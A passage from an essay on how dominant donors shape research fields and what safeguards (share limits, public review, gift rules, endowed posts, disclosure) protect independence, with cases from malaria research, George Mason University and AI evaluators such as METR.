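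Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, thought the memo was "dead right" but blamed the foundation's malaria chief, Regina Rabinovich, rather than the foundation as a whole. He called her autocratic, a description Yamada said was unfair. The WHO was not disinterested either, since it was the fourth-largest recipient of Gates grants, according to Crosscut's *'The Lancet' critique of the Gates Foundation* (2009), which also quotes a grantee as saying that "everyone is a client".

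Nobody tested the memo's claim with data at the time, and Kochi did not list proposals that friendly referees had wrongly approved. *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation’s grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2009) examined 1,094 of the foundation's health grants from the previous decade, worth $8.95 billion, and found that 20 organisations had shared 65% of the money. It also concluded that the foundation made awards through personal networks, without independent peer review. Malaria researchers on Gates-funded programmes disputed this in a reply, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, and added that the list of main recipients was misleading because their programmes passed most of the money on to partners in developing countries. That was a good answer to the charge that rich countries kept the money, but it also means that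 more malaria researchers depended on Gates than the list suggests, which makes Kochi's worry about referees more plausible.

### The odds of an unfunded panel

Independent referees quickly become scarce as one funder supports more of a field. Suppose that a funder supports a share *p* of the researchers in a field, and that an editor picks three referees at random. The chance that none of them is a grantee is (1 − *p*)³, which is 34% if the funder supports 30% of the field and 0.8% if it supports 80%.

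| Share of the field with the funder's grants | Chance that no referee is a grantee | Chance that at least two of the three are grantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 34% | 22% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 90% |

The calculation assumes a field large enough that picking one referee hardly changes the odds for the next. It also assumes that the funder's share of the researchers is known, but published figures usually give its share of the money. For malaria, even that share is uncertain. The world spent as little as $84 million a year on malaria research in the late 1990s, and the Gates Foundation then spent about $1.2 billion over about eight years, or $150 million a year. If other funders had kept spending $84 million a year, the foundation's share would have been 64%, and only about one random panel in 20 would have had no grantee. Other funders may well have increased their spending,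 which would make panels without a grantee more common.

Editors don't pick referees at random and can look for unfunded ones, but in a small field the same few people get all the requests. Suppose a field has 60 researchers, 48 of them grantees, and each writes one paper a year. To give every paper one unfunded referee, the other 12 would each have to review five papers a year.

More importantly, grantees may be strict referees, since researchers who compete for one donor's money have a reason to be hard on each other's proposals. Kochi assumed that their shared interest in the field's reputation would outweigh this rivalry, but either could easily prove stronger. The calculation is therefore better evidence of how a field's reviewing looks to outsiders than of whether its referees make bad decisions.

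### When a dominant scientist dies

Economists have a better way to study dominance over a field, though it has been applied to dominant scientists rather than donors. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed the biomedical subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They used an algorithm to group papers by subject, and compared each subfield with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive. The state of a subfield is unlikely to have caused the scientist's death, so a difference afterwards probably reflects the loss of the scientist.

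After the death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. Most of the latter came from outside the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas, rarely built on the dead scientist's papers, and were especially likely to write highly cited papers. Within five years, their extra papers made up for the drop in collaborators' papers.

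In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 eminent scientists sat on the NIH panels that assess proposals, and another three edited journals, so few could have been turning newcomers away through these roles. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging such a prominent figure was enough to discourage outsiders. A donor who never interferes might have a similar effect if outsiders assume that the money and the good jobs will go to people who share the donor's view.

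Outsiders also entered a subfield less readily when the dead scientist's collaborators held more of its funding or sat on grant panels. This finding is the study's most relevant to concentrated funding but also its weakest, because subfields with well-funded insiders may differ in other ways and the differences in entry were not always statistically significant. The study also covers only the life sciences. Azoulay and colleagues add that keeping outsiders away might even help a very young field, because its members can make progress on shared assumptions without constantly defending them. This is roughly the argument for letting one donor support a field at the start, but they did not test the idea.

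### Careers after the money stops

There is little good evidence on careers. Many programmes count what their former fellows do next, as Manne's centre and MATS did, but without a comparison group these counts can't show whether the programme made a difference. The most useful comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and a programme as selective as MATS must have many of them.

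Myers made this kind of comparison for the NIH's targeted grants. Equally good proposals sometimes had different chances of success because of budget limits unrelated to their quality, so he could compare winners with equally good losers. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the agency wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

That is discouraging for a donor who hopes a single grant will persuade an established scientist to change topics. Donors probably have a better chance with students, who have less past work to abandon. If changing direction is as expensive as Myers estimates, a student who writes a thesis on the donor's topic may also find it hard to leave later. This would help explain why Russell Sage's summer camps and Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellowships looked like good investments, but Myers did not study students.

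Azoulay and colleagues' results suggest what might happen to researchers who depend heavily on one source of support. Collaborators published fewer papers after the scientist's death, and the drop grew over the years with no sign of recovery. Losing a donor may do less damage, because researchers keep their mentor and co-authors. The newcomers, meanwhile, did not publish more in total, because they wrote less in the subfields they had come from. A field that grows after a donor arrives may likewise be drawing people away from other useful work, so its headcount may overstate the benefit.

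Researchers who take company money early in their careers have been a particular concern in public health. *The 'snowball effect'*, an interview study of scientists who had accepted funding from the alcohol industry, notes how little research there is on why people seek such money and how they experience it. Interviews can reveal pressures that grant databases don't record, but they cannot show what the same people would have done with a public grant. Even less is known about what happens to researchers when private money replaces public money. Molecular biologists moved from private to public money in the 1950s, so their success is weak evidence about the reverse.

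### The same trial with a different sponsor

Trust is the easiest of the four channels to study by experiment, because a researcher can change the sponsor's name and keep everything else the same. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of clinical trials of three invented drugs to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 took part. The trials were of high, medium or low quality and differed in features such as sample size, blinding and the number of patients who dropped out. Each summary named a drug company as the funder, named the NIH, or gave no funder. The researchers randomly assigned the combination of quality and funder that a physician saw.

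The physicians recognised good methods, but when a company had funded a trial, they thought it less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Company funding counted against excellent trials about as much as against poor ones, Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012). NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) explains that the physicians knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures. This may have led them to give more attention to the sponsor than they would in everyday practice.

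Kesselheim's team worried about these results because they thought a trial's quality should matter more than its sponsor. But the physicians had some reason to be cautious. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, cite evidence that company funding biases results towards the sponsor's product even after allowing for flaws in the methods. A company can ask a favourable question or leave out an inconvenient result, and readers couldn't detect either from a summary of a well-run trial.

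The public reacts similarly. In a Pew Research Center survey, 58% of American adults said they trusted findings less when they heard that an industry group had funded them, while 10% said they trusted them more. Three experiments on food research asked people to judge imaginary collaborations involving different combinations of a university, a company, a government agency and a non-governmental organisation. Participants found the research less credible when industry was involved, according to Smithsonian magazine's *People Don’t Trust Scientific Research When Companies Are Involved*. The social psychologist Kimin Eom of the Australian National University reports that learning about scientists' financial motives also reduces Americans' trust in science generally.

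Readers would probably trust foundation-funded research less than research funded by the NIH and more than research funded by a drug company. SciPinion's *Funding Bias in Scientific Research*, a poll of experts, found that 63% had high trust in research funded by government, 48% in research funded by non-governmental organisations and 20% in research funded by industry. This is weak evidence, because the poll was small and asked only about broad types of funder. A charity that pays for cancer research and a foundation that hopes to find purpose in evolution might get very different ratings. It would be cheap to repeat Kesselheim's experiment with evolutionary biologists, naming Templeton, the National Science Foundation or no funder. Machine-learning researchers could read the same safety paper with Coefficient Giving, an AI company or a public agency named as its sponsor.

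### From companies to foundations

The findings on topic choice carry over best to foundations. Both the NIH, which wants cures, and Coca-Cola, which wants to sell drinks, get more research on the topics they pay for, so the effect does not depend on a profit motive. Bero and Grundy compare sponsorship to a megaphone that amplifies the views that suit the sponsor. A foundation can amplify views too, even if every grantee already held them sincerely. But the tobacco and food companies had a product to protect, and so a reason to fund research that distracted people from its dangers. Templeton and Open Philanthropy wanted answers to the questions they funded, though they may have hoped for particular ones.

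The evidence that company funding biases results applies much less well to foundations. A drug company can lose a product if a trial fails, whereas Templeton lost nothing comparable when the prayer trial it funded found no benefit. The company findings apply more directly to AI laboratories that study the safety of their own models. How much a funding source reduces readers' trust depends on what they believe about that particular funder, so physicians' distrust of drug companies may or may not extend to foundations.

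No study has randomly assigned whole fields to one large donor or to many small ones. Researchers have come closest by using unplanned events, such as scientists' deaths or, in the study of Manne's economics course, the queue that helped decide when a judge got a place. Even ordinary grants have rarely been tested by experiment. Myers (2023) points out in *Experimentation at NIH* that the NIH has funded some of the most important trials in medicine but has yet to run experiments on its own funding. An agency or foundation could randomly divide a few dozen small research topics between a single program officer and several independent panels. It would then have to wait perhaps 15 years, longer than most program officers stay in their jobs, to see which topics had gained university posts and outside citations.

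## Arrangements meant to protect independence, and how they have worked

To protect independence, donors and the organisations they fund have capped any one donor's share of funding, refused some money, handed review to a public agency, rewritten gift agreements, endowed posts and published their grants. Nobody has compared these arrangements with a control group, so most of the evidence comes from one or two cases.

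### Limits on one donor's share

Many of the top AI safety groups that Coefficient Giving supports want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. Such a limit mainly protects careers, because staff lose only part of their budget if a donor leaves. It should also make it easier for them to publish something the donor dislikes.

Suppose a group wants $3 million a year and will take no more than half of its income from Good Ventures. If other donors give $1 million, Good Ventures can give at most $1 million, and the group has to manage on $2 million even if Good Ventures is willing to pay the rest. A new donor who gives $200,000 allows Good Ventures to add another $200,000, which Coefficient Giving calls an implicit match. With a limit of one third, the same gift would allow Good Ventures to add only $100,000. If a group at the one-half limit loses a $200,000 donor, it may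 also have to give up $200,000 from Good Ventures.

Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches. For example, a group that received $2 million from Good Ventures and $500,000 from everyone else would get 80% of its funding from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures then matched $500,000 in new gifts, its share would fall to 71%. Further matches would bring the share closer to half but never below it, because each one adds as much to Good Ventures' total as to everyone else's. To become a minority funder, Good Ventures would have to cut its own grant or wait for gifts that it does not match.

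Not every group can meet these limits if one donor is large enough. A donor that supplies 70% of a field's money must, on average, supply 70% of the budgets of the groups in it. AI safety probably has enough other money for many groups to meet a limit, but Coefficient Giving does not say how many have. It also advises some of the other donors, so a group that meets its limit may still lack an independent second funder.

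A research group's income can vary widely from year to year. Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical article on AI safety funding. Accounting may explain much of the drop, because charities often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. Redwood had reserves and kept operating.

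### METR and company money

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, partly to find out whether their developers might lose control of them. To protect its perceived independence, METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It has received money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, among many others, and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

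The rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule makes it harder for METR to compete for staff, since it has to hire people who could work at the companies it assesses. Barnes said that fundraising limited METR's recruitment because the companies' pay was rising so fast.

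METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its tests. Companies charge customers for this use by the token, a small unit of text. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that tokens are the companies' main product, so a large free supply is worth millions of dollars. METR could hardly resell the tokens, but it would struggle to do its work if a company stopped providing them.

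The companies' control over access affected METR's biggest assessment so far. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they could remove confidential details, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good relations with the companies influenced these terms and made METR slower to challenge redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central. It stands by its conclusions, and its candour is reassuring, but the companies evidently still had influence even though METR refuses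 their cash.

The policy has not satisfied METR's critics either. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that people had singled out METR staff for their ties to effective altruism and to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that former company employees are well suited to the work.

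The rule also has a gap. As METR states it, the rule covers a company's employees but not its investors. METR has received grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supports. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large round of investment. An early investor may have more to lose from an unfavorable assessment than a junior engineer whose donation METR would have to refuse.

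Other evaluators have made different choices. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, and Apollo relies on conflict-of-interest rules. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, is funded mostly by grants and donations. It also takes some money from large AI companies, including Google, and discloses this in *Our funding*. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

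A common fund would stop an evaluator from depending on the one company it was assessing, but it would not help with results that are bad for the whole industry. Tobacco companies also pooled their money in the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose peer-reviewed projects were less likely to deal with secondhand smoke than those it funded without peer review.

### The National Science Foundation as referee

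In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American public funder of computer science, partnered with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures to open a grant competition called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The planned budget was $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it.

The partnership mainly addressed peer review. Researchers at American universities and nonprofit laboratories sent proposals to the NSF. A program officer chose the reviewers, usually three to ten outside experts with no conflict of interest, and recommended which proposals to fund. A more senior NSF official then approved or rejected the recommendation. The two donors were only observers, though they could read the proposals and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.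 The NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), sets out these rules.

The NSF therefore chose the grants. It announced $10.9 million for the first group in *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, counted 11 projects, including work on safer reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

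The donors had more influence over the programme's subject than over who won its grants. The NSF said the programme built on its "joint goals" with them. The NSF wanted methods for inspecting a model's internal logic and for preventing systems from "competently achieving unintended objectives", both long-standing interests of the AI safety community. But it excluded research on defending systems against attackers, and it required applicants to define safety precisely and explain how they would test it. An engineer could meet these conditions more easily than someone who studies how governments use AI, so the programme would not have resolved Lazar and Nelson's complaint about a narrowly technical agenda.

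*Who Funds the Watchdogs* complains instead that the dominant private funder was now "helping to fund the public one". This is a little unfair, because the donors had little say in the awards. But the programme does not show that the field could win public money without them, and applicants competed only against other safety proposals. A safety project that beat proposals on databases or computer graphics in an ordinary NSF competition would be better evidence of acceptance. The call had only two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and the NSF has since archived it.

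### Koch money at George Mason

A university can protect academics' careers from a donor by deciding for itself whom to hire. George Mason University in Virginia did not fully do so between 2003 and 2011, when it accepted several gifts for economics professorships under agreements that gave donors a role in appointments. One donor was the foundation of Charles Koch, an industrialist who supports libertarian causes.

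Under these agreements, the Charles Koch Foundation had a say in recommending candidates. The foundation says its nominees then went through the university's normal hiring procedure and the faculty could reject them. Donors could also appoint members of advisory boards with the power to act against funded professors who fell below the agreed standards, according to ThinkProgress' *Koch brothers influenced George Mason University*, which drew on the Associated Press. ThinkProgress was a left-wing outlet, but CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university* also reports that the donors had a say in both hiring and firing.

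In *George Mason University's Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency*, published by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a George Mason professor recalls that professors and students spent nearly ten years asking to see the university's donor agreements. Administrators denied throughout that the donations restricted academic freedom. In 2018, days after a judge questioned its refusal, the university released the documents to Samantha Parsons, a former student who had made several unsuccessful requests under public-records law.

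The university's president, Ángel Cabrera, then told the faculty that the agreements did not meet the "standards of academic independence" he expected of any gift. He added that they had not given donors control, and that all but the earliest left the final decision to the university's procedures (Nonprofit Quarterly). The foundation's defence was similar. Both accounts may be accurate, but a right to nominate still gives influence to a donor who is paying for the post, because a department that rejects every nominee may end up without the post. The right to nominate also makes the appointment weaker evidence of academic acceptance, since outsiders cannot tell whether the economists would have chosen the same person without it.

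Several changes followed:

- The faculty senate asked for a permanent online database that would show every gift agreement within 30 days, with donors' names removed if they wanted anonymity. It also wanted two professors on the committee that reviews gifts (The Christian Science Monitor's *George Mason faculty wants disclosure of Koch agreements*).
- Cabrera ordered an inquiry. The panel found troubling language in 29 of 300 active agreements that paid for faculty positions, and recommended more openness and more faculty involvement, according to Higher Ed Dive. The agreements from 2003 to 2011 had by then expired or become void.
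- The Koch foundation published a later agreement with the economics department on its own website.

UnKoch My Campus, the campaign group where Parsons had gone to work, complained in *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018) that the panel had ignored centres such as Mercatus, a free-market research centre at the university that had received millions of dollars from the foundation. The omission is serious because a donor who can no longer influence a department's appointments may be able to get what it wants through a centre at the same university. Gift rules also don't restrict which subjects a donor funds, so even an agreement with no improper conditions would have paid for more economists of the kind Koch hoped to see.

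### Permanent posts and public lists

A donor who endows a chair gives the university a lump sum, which it invests. If the university spends 4% of the fund each year, a $5 million gift will provide $200,000 a year indefinitely. The donor cannot threaten to stop paying, so the professor can publish results the donor dislikes without risking the post.

The Koestler chair at Edinburgh shows how much freedom a professor can have. Koestler left his money for parapsychology, but Robert Morris spent much of his time on deception and faulty memory, and there was no living donor to object. By contrast, the *George Mason University Foundation Gift Agreement* (2018), which the Koch foundation published, runs for seven years and allows early termination, so anyone whose salary depends on such an agreement has a reason to think about renewal.

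Permanence matters for AI evaluation too, because someone has to keep monitoring a system after its release. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that all twelve African projects it examined relied on temporary grants, computing credits or similar resources. None had documented a permanent team with its own computing and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's AI safety institute came closest but lacked the computing. But permanence also protects bad ideas. An endowed chair in eugenics would have been harder to close in 1939 than an office the Carnegie Institution funded annually.

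Published grant lists help outsiders judge independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) used public records to trace ties between AI companies, effective altruist charities and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applied this test to the whole network, asking how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and one of the charities was called "Carboniferous Giving".

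The comparison is effective but not quite fair, because many of these donors started funding AI safety before they had any stake in an AI company. Still, Bak-Coleman could make the argument only because the organisations had disclosed so much, whereas critics at George Mason had to fight for years to get the information they needed. Disclosure can therefore make an open donor look worse than a secretive one, and physicians' reactions to the names of drug companies suggest that it may reduce trust even in careful researchers.

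Lists of funders also leave out a lot. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that AI companies cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about the testing of new models. The companies did 68% of the evaluations themselves, and the outside evaluators' funding was more concentrated than chance would explain. But the study could count only disclosed funding. METR classifies some of its funding information as confidential, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

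Regranting makes it harder to trace money to its original donor. Gyges reports that METR recently received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a large research organisation, that Coefficient Giving had funded. METR's website names neither among its supporters, though the list is incomplete. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits there is no proof. Public lists of supporters would be more useful if they named the original donor as well as the organisation that made the final grant.

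### How the safeguards compare

The table compares these arrangements with three that other donors have tried: regranting, as at FQXi and the Future Fund; tests agreed on by rival researchers, as in the consciousness experiments; and a planned end to funding, as when Olin closed.

| Arrangement | Where it helps most | What the funder can still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on one donor's share | Careers | Which groups to support, and what to recommend to other donors |
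| Refusing company money | Perceived independence | Whether evaluators get access to the company's models |
| Review by a public agency | Peer review | The subject of the competition, jointly with the agency |
| University gift rules | Careers | Which subjects get new posts |
| Endowed posts | Careers | The subject, once |
| Published grants | Perceived independence | Everything, but in public |
| Regranting | Topic choice, if the regrantors disagree with the donor | Who the regrantors are |
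| Tests agreed by rivals | Peer review | Which rivals get a test |
| Planned exit | All four, but only afterwards | Nothing |

The evidence of donor influence is strongest for the choice of subject, but most of these safeguards protect decisions made after that choice. A second donor with different interests would do more to keep the choice of topics independent than any of these procedures, but no policy can create one. Tests agreed on by rival researchers are the only arrangement here that directly produces evidence about whether a field's claims are true. However, they require rival theories that make different predictions, and no experiment could settle whether forgiveness or catastrophic risk deserves more research.

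A donor's planned exit is the hardest arrangement to fake, because a field that keeps its posts and grants after the donor leaves must have found support elsewhere. It is also the riskiest for researchers. Russell Sage could reduce its spending on behavioural economics because universities already paid most of the senior people. An independent AI safety group has no university to pay its staff if its donor leaves.

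### What safeguards cost

Donors can object that this caution defeats the purpose of private money. The NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months of a deadline, while the Future Fund usually approved its regrantors' choices within 72 hours. The NSF also returned proposals unread if they lacked any of four required sections, so a researcher with a strange idea and no clear way to test it might not have reached a reviewer.

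Panels may also reject the unusual work that private donors are best placed to support. Open Philanthropy's larger grant to MIRI in 2017 was based mainly on one researcher's enthusiasm, and most of its advisers would probably have voted against it. A committee of economists in 1983 might well have refused to fund Thaler's year with a psychologist.

The argument against sending every grant to a panel is a good one, but it relies on the successes people remember. Robert Jahn's laboratory at Princeton also avoided public grant panels, and in 28 years it never found an effect that persuaded other scientists. The argument is much weaker against the other safeguards. George Mason University would have lost no time by keeping donors out of appointments, and a foundation can publish a grant the day after making it.

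A share limit does more harm when there are few other donors. A new field may have none, and a strict limit would then keep its first groups very small or stop them from starting. It makes more sense to introduce limits and outside review as a field grows, when there are more donors and referees and more people's jobs depend on the main funder. A donor who wants to back an unpopular idea before then can at least publish the case against it, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016 when it funded MIRI and released the unflattering reviews.
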